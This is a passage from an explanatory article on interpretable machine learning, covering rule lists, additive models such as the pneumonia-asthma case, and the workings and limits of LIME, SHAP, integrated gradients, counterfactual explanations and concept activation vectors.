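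Short, accurate lists are hard to find because there are so many possible lists. CORELS scores each one by adding its error on the training data to a fixed penalty for every rule. If the penalty is 0.01, an extra rule is worth having only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. The algorithm builds lists one rule at a time and drops any that could not beat the best list so far, whatever rules were added. Suppose that best list has three rules and an error of 33 percent, for a total of 0.36. If the first two rules of another list already misclassify 35 percent of people, its total must be at least 0.37. Later rules apply only to people whom the first two didn't cover, so they can't undo those mistakes. CORELS can therefore discard every list that begins with those two rules.

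Once CORELS has examined or eliminated every list, it has proved that no list made from the same conditions has a lower total on the training data. This took under a minute with the Florida records. The proof does not rule out a more accurate model of another kind.

### One curve for each feature

A few rules cannot express gradual effects, such as a risk that rises steadily with age. Generalised additive models can. They give each feature a curve of its own and add up the values. If p is the probability of some outcome, such as a patient's death, the model is:

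log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The left-hand side is the log odds, which turns a probability into a number that can take any value. β₀ is a baseline, and each fⱼ is the curve for one feature. The last sum adds the joint effects of a few pairs of features, which the separate curves miss, and a person can view each joint effect as a coloured map. Logistic regression is the special case with no pairs, where every curve is a straight line. A popular modern version, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), builds each curve from many small decision trees, so its shape can follow the data.

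*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) presents such a model for predicting whether a patient with pneumonia will die. The baseline log odds are about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10 percent chance of death. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If every other term is zero, a patient with both has log odds of at least −0.85, or at least a 30 percent chance of dying. Being under 50 subtracts 0.27 from the baseline, which lowers the chance to about 8 percent if every other term is zero.

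In the small loan network described earlier, the effect of extra income depended on every other number in the application. In an additive model, the curve for age adds the same amount to the log odds of every 86-year-old, and the effect of one feature depends on another only if the model lists the two as a pair.

### Pneumonia patients with asthma

Caruana and colleagues were returning to a problem from the mid-1990s. A large American project had tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with a separation score of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team nevertheless decided that the neural networks were too risky to use on real patients.

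The reason came from a less accurate method that learned readable rules. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the records because doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their risk of death below that of other patients. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma would have lost the care that kept their risk low.

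The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern from the same patients. They could have fixed this problem, for example by removing asthma from the data and retraining, but they worried about other patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received aggressive treatment, and a network might then have recommended sending them home. The team accepted the loss of accuracy and chose logistic regression, where they could correct the asthma problem by changing a single weight.

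Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on another 4,352. The model had 56 terms, one for each of 46 features and ten for pairs of features.

| Model | Separation score |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Additive model, single features only | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 |

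The neural networks of the 1990s had outperformed logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, so the additive model came close to matching them.

Its graph for asthma showed the same drop in risk. An expert can repair the model by setting this term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. The other terms stay as they are. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so removing one does not bias the predictions as a whole. As the team had feared, asthma was not the only problem. The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the 1990s rules had missed the patterns for chest pain and heart disease, but the neural networks had probably learned them.

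A test on held-out patients would not have revealed this. The patients with asthma in that group had received the same intensive care, so asthma predicted survival there too, and the repaired model would probably score slightly worse. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unrepaired model is right for a health insurer, which wants to predict what will happen under the usual care, but wrong for a doctor deciding what care to give. The pneumonia case is therefore better evidence for inspectable models than a comparison of scores, because the dangerous pattern improved the scores.

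Readers still have to recognise a bad pattern. Asthma stood out because doctors know it makes pneumonia more dangerous. The same model's small jumps in risk at ages 67 and 86 are harder to interpret. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may explain the first, through changes in activity and insurance, while the second could reflect how doctors treat the very old or could be an accident of the data. Repairing the model also involves guesswork, because few asthma patients in the records went without intensive care, so the data cannot show how high the corrected risk should be. Removing the asthma term may also leave part of the old pattern in related features such as wheezing.

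### Why a simple model is often good enough

Rudin's explanation for the success of simple models rests on the Rashomon set, which takes its name from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film about four conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as every model f in some class that satisfies:

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ

Here L is the error on the training data, f* is the best model in the class and θ is a small tolerance. If the best model is wrong 33 percent of the time and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set contains every model with an error of up to 34 percent.

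When thousands of different models fit the data almost equally well, a simple rule is likely to approximate at least one of them closely enough to fit about as well too. This is unlikely when only one intricate model fits well. Even a large set of well-fitting models could in principle contain only complicated ones, so to prove that it includes a simple one, Semenova and colleagues have to assume that simple models can approximate the complicated ones well.

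Measuring the set directly is difficult, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a quick check. An analyst runs several very different algorithms on the same data. If they all score about the same, the set is probably large, and a simple model is worth looking for.

Noise in the data helps to explain why simple models so often perform about as well as complex ones. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, show that when data are noisier, a larger share of models perform nearly as well as the best one. Whether someone is arrested again depends partly on luck and on where the police are, so no model predicts it very well and a crude one does about as well as any. The argument gives much less reason to expect a simple model to work for recognising a bird in a photograph, because the picture nearly always determines the answer, though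 in a complicated way.

Two models in a large Rashomon set that are each right about 665 people out of 1,000 could disagree about as many as 670 of them, if they never make the same mistake. A defendant's prediction may therefore depend on which of many equally accurate models the court happened to adopt. A defendant who can read the chosen rule can see this and complain, but the rule's accuracy is no reason to prefer it to an equally accurate one that would have cleared them.

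### How much accuracy does an inspectable model cost?

Additive models do well in recent comparisons on tabular data, but results differ on how they compare with the best opaque models. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), a test on 40 datasets, the additive model EBM had the best average rank. It was level with LightGBM and slightly ahead of XGBoost, two popular programs that add up large numbers of decision trees. On the 24 real datasets, LightGBM led narrowly, with an average separation score of 0.909 against 0.908. Two models that are more compact and easier to read than an EBM trailed the leaders by 0.006 to 0.014. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) also ranks EBM above XGBoost, but for predicting quantities rather than categories.

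In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) report less favourable results. They chose 51 datasets from 1,053 by hand, tried up to 200 settings for each model and combined the best ones. They rated the models with the Elo system from chess. EBM reached 1292, well above an untuned random forest at 1000, but the best neural network reached 1569. A gap of 277 points means the network should beat EBM on about five datasets out of six. On the average dataset, the most accurate method had 14.4 percent less error than EBM. If EBM had a separation score of 0.80 on a yes-or-no question, the most accurate method would score about 0.83.

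Tuning may account for part of the disagreement, since XGBoost with default settings ranked below a tuned EBM in TabArena. But opaque models are improving. Networks pretrained on many other tables did best on the smaller datasets in 2025, and *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a newer one. Rudin's claim that there is often no significant difference was easier to defend in 2018 than it is now, although the difference is still small on many datasets.

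It is also hard to know in advance which inspectable model to try. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen inspectable methods on 216 datasets. EBM and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, were generally best at predicting quantities. For sorting cases into two groups, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics did not show which would do best. So an organisation that has tried only one inspectable model has not shown that it needs an opaque one.

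None of these rankings would penalize a model for relying on the asthma pattern, because the test cases come from the same sources as the training cases, as with the held-out COVID-19 X-rays. A hospital comparing a network that scores 0.83 with an additive model that scores 0.80 has to consider whether part of the network's lead comes from patterns like this.

### Models too long to read

Additive models can also have too many terms for people to check. Caruana and colleagues built a second additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 features. It was as accurate as boosted trees but had 4,456 terms. They looked at only the six terms that raised the risk most for each of three patients. For one patient, these included 19 hospital stays in the past year. This explains a single prediction well, but a pattern as dangerous as the one for asthma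 could go unnoticed among the thousands of other terms.

A single term can be unreadable too. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, complains that the maps for pairs of features are often so irregular that practitioners cannot compare them with their knowledge of the subject. Koike's alternative allows each pair only one smooth bump. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as an additive model without pairs and nearly as accurate as models with pairs. Inspectability is therefore a matter of degree, and an organisation can formally meet a requirement for it with a model that no one has read.

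### Images and named concepts

A rule list or a curve for each pixel wouldn't help anyone understand a model that works on photographs, because a single pixel, unlike a column for age in a table, means nothing by itself. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that deep networks are generally the best models where data are plentiful. Writing and conversation are even less like tabular data, and no inspectable model can do them. A chatbot that drafts a contract produces thousands of words, with no single score to divide among a list of features.

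For images, Rudin proposes building readable steps into the network itself. Her group's bird classifier learns typical parts of each species from its training pictures, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It compares a new photograph with these parts and adds up the similarities to choose a species. The comparisons are the actual computation, and Rudin reports that the classifier is about as accurate as an ordinary network. But a deep network still measures the similarity, so a user can see that it matched two throats without knowing whether it responded to their colour, their texture or the lighting. Rudin told Nautilus, in *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?*, that interpretations in areas like vision are "completely within the eye of the beholder."

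Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced under that name in 2020, use words instead of pictures. One part of the model takes the image and scores each concept on a list that people have chosen. For an X-ray of an arthritic knee, the list might include bone spurs and a narrowed joint. A second, simpler part uses only these scores to estimate how severe the arthritis is. If a doctor notices that the model has missed a bone spur, she can correct the score and get a new answer. Someone has to label the concepts in the training images first, and the list can contain only what people already know to look for. Vedaldi's imagined mammogram network, which found a sign of cancer unknown to medicine, could not work this way.

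The scores can also carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. Suppose the model gives bone spurs a score of 0.91 in X-rays from one hospital and 0.93 in those from another. A doctor will read both as "bone spurs present", but the second part of the model can use the difference to tell the hospitals apart, and may predict worse arthritis at the one with sicker patients. Researchers call this concept leakage. Training can produce it unintentionally, because extra information in the scores can reduce the error in the final prediction. Rounding every score to yes or no removes most of this information, but often makes the model less accurate.

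### Does a readable label mean what it says?

John Wentworth, an independent AI researcher, thinks labels mislead people about much simpler models too. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* discusses a textbook diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, and either can make the pavement wet. The diagram looks easy to understand because of the words, but a program using it would behave the same way if someone replaced "rain" and "sprinkler" with random strings of letters. Nothing in the mathematics guarantees that the variable called "rain" tracks rain. Wentworth thinks interpreting a model means finding out what its internal quantities correspond to in the world, and that this is as hard for a labelled diagram as for a neural network.

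One reader replied that a model that solves a problem with five unlabelled quantities is clearly easier to interpret than one that needs 5,000, but that neither model is readable if they need a trillion and a quadrillion. This seems right, and it limits Wentworth's argument to models large enough to need many variables that they learn for themselves.

Labels are also more reliable when they describe the inputs. In the pneumonia data, someone recorded whether each patient had asthma, and a researcher can find out how. A concept score, by contrast, comes from a network, and its designers named it for what they hoped it would measure. Still, the pneumonia data partly support Wentworth's point. They list a heart rate of zero for 91 percent of patients, because zero was the code for a rate that was normal or unmeasured. A reader who took the label literally would have misunderstood the curve.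 Caruana and colleagues discovered this because the curve looked so strange.

### Should the law require inspectable models?

Rudin suggested that governments could ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an inspectable one performs equally well. *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* (Guillaud, 2026) quotes the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who similarly proposes that lawmakers could require operators of automated systems to use inspectable models, at least where performance is equivalent. He thinks the obstacle is commercial, since nobody will pay for a model that consists of a few conditions people can apply in their heads.

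Some customers want inspectable models. Nautilus reports that Dmitry Malioutov, a researcher at IBM, offered an insurance company a neural network and a less accurate set of rules, and the company chose the rules. But this customer was going to use the model itself, so it had an interest in understanding it. The company that sells COMPAS has less reason to offer an inspectable model, because a wrong score can contribute to a prison sentence for the defendant, not for the company.

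A law of this kind would have to define equal performance. In a test on 1,000 people, chance can easily move an accuracy of 66 percent up or down by three points, so a seller could run a small test and present a lucky result as proof that its opaque model is better. The law would also have to specify who looks for the inspectable alternative, because a company that profits from secrecy has little reason to search hard. Rudin's weaker proposal avoids part of this problem by requiring organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate inspectable methods are on the same task. Buyers could then judge whether the difference justified using the opaque model, and critics with access to the data could try to build a better inspectable one.

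## How do techniques for explaining opaque models work?

An organisation that keeps an opaque model can still turn to post-hoc explanations. The best-known methods answer different questions:

| Question | Methods | Example of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs mattered? | LIME, SHAP, saliency maps, integrated gradients | Income added 0.45 to the score. |
| What would have changed the result? | Counterfactual explanations | With slightly lower debts, you would have got the loan. |
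| Which human concept was in play? | Concept activation vectors | Stripes usually raise the score for "zebra". |

All of these answers are about the model. An explanation of a wrong diagnosis can be perfectly accurate.

### LIME: fitting a simple model around one case

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave almost like a weighted sum for inputs close to a given case, just as a small piece of a curved surface looks almost flat. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), where they warned against acting on medical predictions "on blind faith".

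One of their examples is a classifier that sorts online posts by whether they are about atheism or Christianity. To explain its output for one post, LIME does the following:

1. Perturb the input. The software deletes random words to make thousands of altered versions of the post.
2. Query the model. It runs every version through the classifier and records the output.
3. Weight the samples. Versions close to the original count for more than versions with most of the words missing.
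4. Fit a simple model. The software finds the weighted sum of a few words, perhaps ten, that best reproduces the recorded outputs. The weights of those words are the explanation.

For a photograph, the software greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words. The general objective is:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the opaque model, x is the case to explain, and g is a candidate from a family G of simple models. Each z is an altered version of x, and z′ lists which words it kept. L is the total squared error of g, with each version weighted by its closeness to x, πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is the distance from x and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Ω penalises complexity, here by capping the number of words g can use.

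The classifier correctly labeled 94 percent of held-out posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training posts, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group. On a new collection of web pages about religion, the classifier correctly labeled only 57 percent.

LIME needs no access to a model's weights, so it works on any model that the user can run many times. In 2016, an explanation based on 5,000 samples took under three seconds on a laptop for a forest of 1,000 decision trees, but about ten minutes for a large image network.

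The method assumes that a simple model can fit the neighbourhood, and somebody has to decide how wide the neighbourhood is. In the small loan network described earlier, an applicant who earns $30,000, spends half of it on debts and has missed no payments scores −0.05. She would score 0.1 with one missed payment and −0.5 with two. If LIME varies only this input and gives almost no weight to the version with two missed payments, the fitted line rises by 0.15 per missed payment. If all three versions count equally, the line falls by 0.225 per missed payment. Depending on σ, LIME could therefore show that missed payments help her or hurt her, without any error in the calculation.

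Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the software can measure how well the simple model fits the samples and show the user the result. They also note that the chosen terms cannot express some behaviour. For example, a list of patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro".

If the fit is good, deleting the listed words from this post should change the score roughly as the weights indicate. The same words may not matter in other posts.

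### SHAP: dividing the score among the inputs

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide the proceeds of a joint project among the people who contributed to it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied his method to models under the name SHAP. The model's inputs, or features, take the place of the people. The proceeds are the difference between the model's score for a case and the score it would give with no information about that case.

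Suppose a loan model gives a score of 0.2 when it knows neither an applicant's income nor her payment history. The score is 0.5 with income only, 0.3 with payment history only, and 0.9 with both. How much credit a feature gets depends on which one the model learns first, so SHAP averages over both orders:

| Order | Credit to income | Credit to payment history |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
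| Payment history first | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The two averages add up to 0.7, which is the whole rise from 0.2 to 0.9.

For any number of features, the credit to feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of features other than i, n is the number of features, and v(S) is the score when the model is given only the features in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, this share is always one half.

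Lundberg and Lee argue for Shapley values because no other method that explains a score as a sum of credits has all three of these properties: the credits add up to the score, a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

The averages don't show how features work together. In the loan example, income alone adds 0.3 and payment history alone adds 0.1. The other 0.3 appears only when the model has both, and SHAP splits it equally between them. An applicant who sees only the final 0.45 and 0.25 can't tell whether the two features contribute independently. She also can't infer how a pay rise would change her score, because 0.45 is the effect of giving the model her current income, not the effect of raising it.

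Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the score for every possible group of features. There are about a million groups for 20 features and a billion for 30, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of groups. Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's fitting procedure produces Shapley values if the samples are weighted correctly, with the largest weights on samples that keep almost all or almost none of the features. Much faster methods exist for models that are weighted sums or are made of decision trees.

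### What does it mean not to know someone's income?

Most models can't run with an input missing, so the software has to fill in a stand-in value. The 0.5 for "income only" therefore depends on what the software entered for payment history. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that the same prediction has many Shapley values, despite the uniqueness theorem, because researchers choose the stand-in value in different ways.

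The choice of comparison group can reverse a SHAP explanation. Suppose a model is a weighted sum in which every $10,000 of income adds 0.1 to the score. SHAP calculates income's contribution by multiplying its weight by the difference between the applicant's income and the group's average. An applicant who earns $30,000 gets −0.2 for income if the group averages $50,000, but +0.1 if it averages $20,000.

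A lender explaining a refusal might compare the applicant with people it approved. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) warns that the contributions assigned to the applicant's features can add up exactly to the difference in scores without showing that the comparison group was appropriate. Even when the group is fixed, software usually draws a sample from it, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that a different sample can produce a different explanation of the same prediction.

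Related features cause another difficulty. Imagine a town where everyone in the north has a high income and everyone in the south has a low one, with half the applicants from each side. A model gives a score of 1 for a high income and 0 for a low one, and ignores addresses. For a northern applicant there are two ways to share out the rise from the average of 0.5 to 1:

- The software can draw stand-ins from all applicants, whatever it already knows about this one. Income then gets the full 0.5 and address gets nothing. Researchers call this the interventional approach.
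- It can draw stand-ins only from applicants who match on the known features. Her address now reveals her income, so whichever feature comes first gets the whole 0.5, and each gets 0.25 on average. This is the conditional approach.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither the interventional nor the conditional approach is right in general. Someone checking whether the lender uses addresses needs the interventional approach, because the conditional one gives credit to a feature the model doesn't use. But the interventional approach also runs the model on combinations that don't occur, such as a southern applicant with a high income, and a learned model's output for these may mean very little. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Janzing and colleagues recommend the interventional approach for almost every purpose, while Aas and colleagues reject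 it for risk management. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), the SHAP software uses the interventional approach by default.

The format of the data also affects SHAP explanations. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that grouping ages into ranges can make age look much less important for the same person. A SHAP chart is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows the comparison group, the kind of stand-in and how the features were prepared.

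### Saliency maps and integrated gradients

Someone with access to a network's weights can calculate how much a tiny change to each input would change the score. This rate of change is the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to draw saliency maps of photographs, in which a pixel is bright if a small change to it would have a large effect on the score. A map takes very little computation, because it needs only a single backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses. The maps contain information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to locate objects in a 2013 contest, with a network that had learned only from image labels, and had an error rate of 46 percent, against 30 percent for the winner.

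A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, and larger ones can have the opposite effect. For the loan applicant with one missed payment, the gradient for missed payments is −0.6, which suggests that the missed payment lowered her score. Yet removing it would lower her score further, from 0.1 to −0.05. A gradient can also be zero for an input that matters a lot, if the score has levelled off.

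Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), deals with both problems by comparing the input with a baseline. For images, the baseline is usually a black picture. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies this average by how much the input changed:

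IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

F is the network's score, x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The credits for all the inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′).

For the loan applicant, the baseline could be the same person with no missed payments. Between zero and half a missed payment, the gradient is +0.9. Unit B then drops to zero, and the gradient is −0.6 for the rest of the way. The average is 0.15, which equals the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's. The method runs the network on impossible inputs, such as half a missed payment.

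As with SHAP, the result depends on the baseline used for comparison. With a black baseline, xᵢ − xᵢ′ is zero for every black pixel, so black pixels get no credit even if the network recognises a black cat by its colour. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores close to zero and contains no signal, but they acknowledge that random noise also fits this description. Their method usually needs between 20 and 300 gradient calculations, and users can check that they did enough by adding up the credits.

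Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even with the same baseline. For example, a score might be the smaller of two inputs that start at 0 and rise to 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input that ends at 1, because that input limits the score throughout. Shapley values split the credit equally, because the score can't rise until both inputs have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

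They also argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its type with certain desirable properties. Other researchers found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) then gave new sets of conditions, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies. Such results help people who already want those properties, but they don't show that a doctor or a loan applicant should want them.

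Developers have used the method to find faults in their networks. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts how molecules behave and noticed that atoms with different neighbours were getting identical credit, which they traced to a flaw in the network's design. But a doctor cannot tell from a highlighted patch on a scan what the network responded to there, and the same problem arises with Rudin's bird classifier. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) also proves that SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than guessing at some questions about how a model behaves.

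### Counterfactual explanations: the nearest input that flips the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining a decision by telling people what would have changed it. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earns £30,000, and that it would have approved her at £45,000. She can use this explanation without knowing how the model works internally.

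To find such a statement, the software keeps the model fixed and searches for a new input x′ that solves:

argmin over x′ of max over λ of [ λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) ]

The first part penalises any gap between the new score and the desired score y′. The second part, d, is the distance from the person's real data. The software increases λ until the new score is close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread in the data and adding the results. This tends to produce explanations in which only one or two features change.

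The loan applicant with no missed payments has a score of −0.05 and needs a score above zero. Any one of these changes would be enough:

- an income about $2,400 higher, with the same debt share
- a debt share of 48.7 percent instead of 50 percent
- one missed payment

Which counterfactual is nearest depends on how distance is measured. Suppose incomes typically vary by $10,000 and debt shares by 10 percentage points. The income change then has a distance of 0.24 and the debt change 0.13, so the software would report the debt change. If debt shares typically vary by only 5 points, the debt distance doubles to 0.26 and the software would report the income change. At about 5.4 points, the two changes are equally near, and so is every mixture of them. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several counterfactuals.

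The third change is useless as advice, since telling an applicant to miss a payment would be absurd. But it is still an accurate description of the model, and it gives her a good reason to complain about the model.

The first change is also odd, because it treats the features as independent. If her income rises and her debt share stays the same, her debts must have grown. With debts fixed at $15,000 a year, an income rise of about $600 would be enough, because it would also reduce her debt share. Wachter and colleagues accept this weakness. Accurate models of cause and effect are hard to build, and a simple counterfactual can still help a person notice an error in her data.

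They tested the method on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. With a crude measure of distance, one student needed an earlier grade average of 8.4 to reach an average prediction, which is impossible. With a measure adjusted for each feature's spread, the student instead needed an exam score of 34.9 rather than 18.3. For both black students in the example, the nearest counterfactual also changed their race to white, which is evidence that race affected their predictions.

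The counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged, but that doesn't show that race was irrelevant for those students. A counterfactual gives one set of changes that would be enough to alter the model's output, and features outside that set may matter just as much.

Anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual with a single query, which is a considerable advantage over LIME and SHAP. However, the lender may replace the model before the applicant has paid off her debts, so meeting the counterfactual's conditions doesn't guarantee her a loan. The method also works poorly on images, where the nearest input with a different label often looks identical to the original. Attackers use nearly the same search to fool image classifiers.

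### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, developed a test of whether a network responded to a concept such as stripes, something a list of pixels doesn't show. The test doesn't require retraining the network or building it around named concepts. The user collects photographs of striped things (about 30 can be enough) and some random photographs. The software runs both sets through the network, records the outputs of one internal layer, and fits a flat boundary between the two sets of outputs. The concept activation vector is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.

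The software next calculates, for each of many zebra photographs, whether a small step in this direction inside the network would raise the score for "zebra". If it would for 90 percent of them, the concept's score is 0.9. Any set of photographs yields some direction, even a meaningless one, so Kim and colleagues repeat the process, typically 500 times, with different random photographs. They discard the concept if its scores don't differ reliably from 0.5.

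The method assumes that a concept corresponds to a single direction in the layer and that the examples capture the concept. If most of the striped examples are shirts, the direction may partly represent clothing. A score of 0.9 means that stripes push the model toward "zebra" for 90 percent of the zebra images, but the effect on each could be tiny. The user also has to think of the concept first, as with concept bottleneck models.

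### Which methods do people use?

SHAP is the usual choice for tabular data. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, 81 percent of those using AI applied some explanation method. Feature importance, which ranks inputs by their overall influence on a model, was the most common at 72 percent, followed by SHAP at 64 percent. SHAP's popularity partly reflects the models these firms use. Gradient boosting was the most common type, with 32 percent of all uses, and SHAP can explain its many decision trees quickly.

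SHAP is common elsewhere too. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found it in 17 studies, more than any other method. Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to draw a coarse heat map over an image, came second with 7. Of 15 experts on text models interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 8 had used SHAP, 7 had used LIME, and 6 had used gradient methods such as integrated gradients. For chatbots, researchers also study the explanations the models write and the circuits inside the models.

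Counterfactual software is widely available, and *XAI-Arena* (2026) lists one such program, DiCE, as a common method. Concept methods are more prominent in research than in practice. For *Position* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from 2023 and 2024. About 31 percent dealt with concepts and 18 percent with crediting individual inputs. But when the team surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, 71 percent had used a method that credits inputs. The respondents named 16 different techniques in total.

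Respondents most often chose a method because it was easy to use or well documented (53 percent) or because it was popular (47 percent). Only 29 percent mentioned rigorous research behind it. Three-quarters said the explanations had helped at least moderately, although 44 percent said they didn't know how to check whether an explanation was good.

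## Are these explanations true of the model?

Many practitioners don't know how to check an explanation, and Rudin thinks any explanation of an opaque model would fail a strict check. Rudin writes that "explanations must be wrong", meaning that they must sometimes differ from what the model computes. If an explanation always matched the model, it would amount to the model itself, and an organisation could use it and discard the original.

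This dilemma applies best to surrogates, which are readable models that imitate an opaque one, either everywhere or close to one case, as LIME's weighted sums do. If a short rule list gave the same answer as a network for every possible applicant, a bank would have little reason to keep the network. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes methods that require such perfect agreement, but it is usually unattainable. Even Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, accepts proofs that finding an explanation both readable and exact is computationally intractable for most models.

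Rudin imagines a surrogate that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, and argues that nobody can trust its explanations if a tenth of them are incorrect. But a bank can run both models on an applicant's data and discard the explanation if their answers differ. The cases where the models agree are more worrying, because a surrogate can reach the same answer in a different way. A surrogate can also agree 90 percent of the time without explaining anything. If a lender's model refuses one applicant in ten, a surrogate that approves everybody will agree with it that often.

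Rudin uses the COMPAS rearrest score to show how an explanation can work differently from the model it explains. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. A surrogate that uses race could then match most of the scores and still be wrong about how COMPAS produces them. Someone with access to COMPAS could test this by changing only a defendant's recorded race and seeing whether the score changed, but the company keeps the formula secret.

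The dilemma is much weaker against explanations that don't try to replace the model. In the small loan network described earlier, one applicant's missed payment raised her score from −0.05 to 0.1. That statement is completely true, though a bank couldn't use it in place of the model to assess applicants. An incomplete statement like this misleads people only if they read more into it than it contains.

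Rudin also objects that some explanations are incomplete. One photograph of a dog produces nearly the same heat map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". The map shows where the network responded but not what it did with that part of the picture. Researchers who print only the map for the correct label hide this problem. Rudin would prefer to call many of these outputs "summaries of predictions".

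### Does the map depend on the network?

An explanation can also be false of a model because it barely depends on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing the learned weights of image networks with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and drawing a new saliency map at each stage. A map that depends on what the network learned should change a great deal.

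Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the researchers scrambled the network, but maps from guided backpropagation stayed the same however much of it they scrambled. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that makes the pictures crisper by discarding negative values on the way back through the network.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained new networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the wrong labels with over 95 percent accuracy but could only guess on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten digit, as though the network had learned to recognise it. The researchers also found that such maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. People had found the maps convincing because an outline of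 a bird seems a good explanation for the answer "bird".

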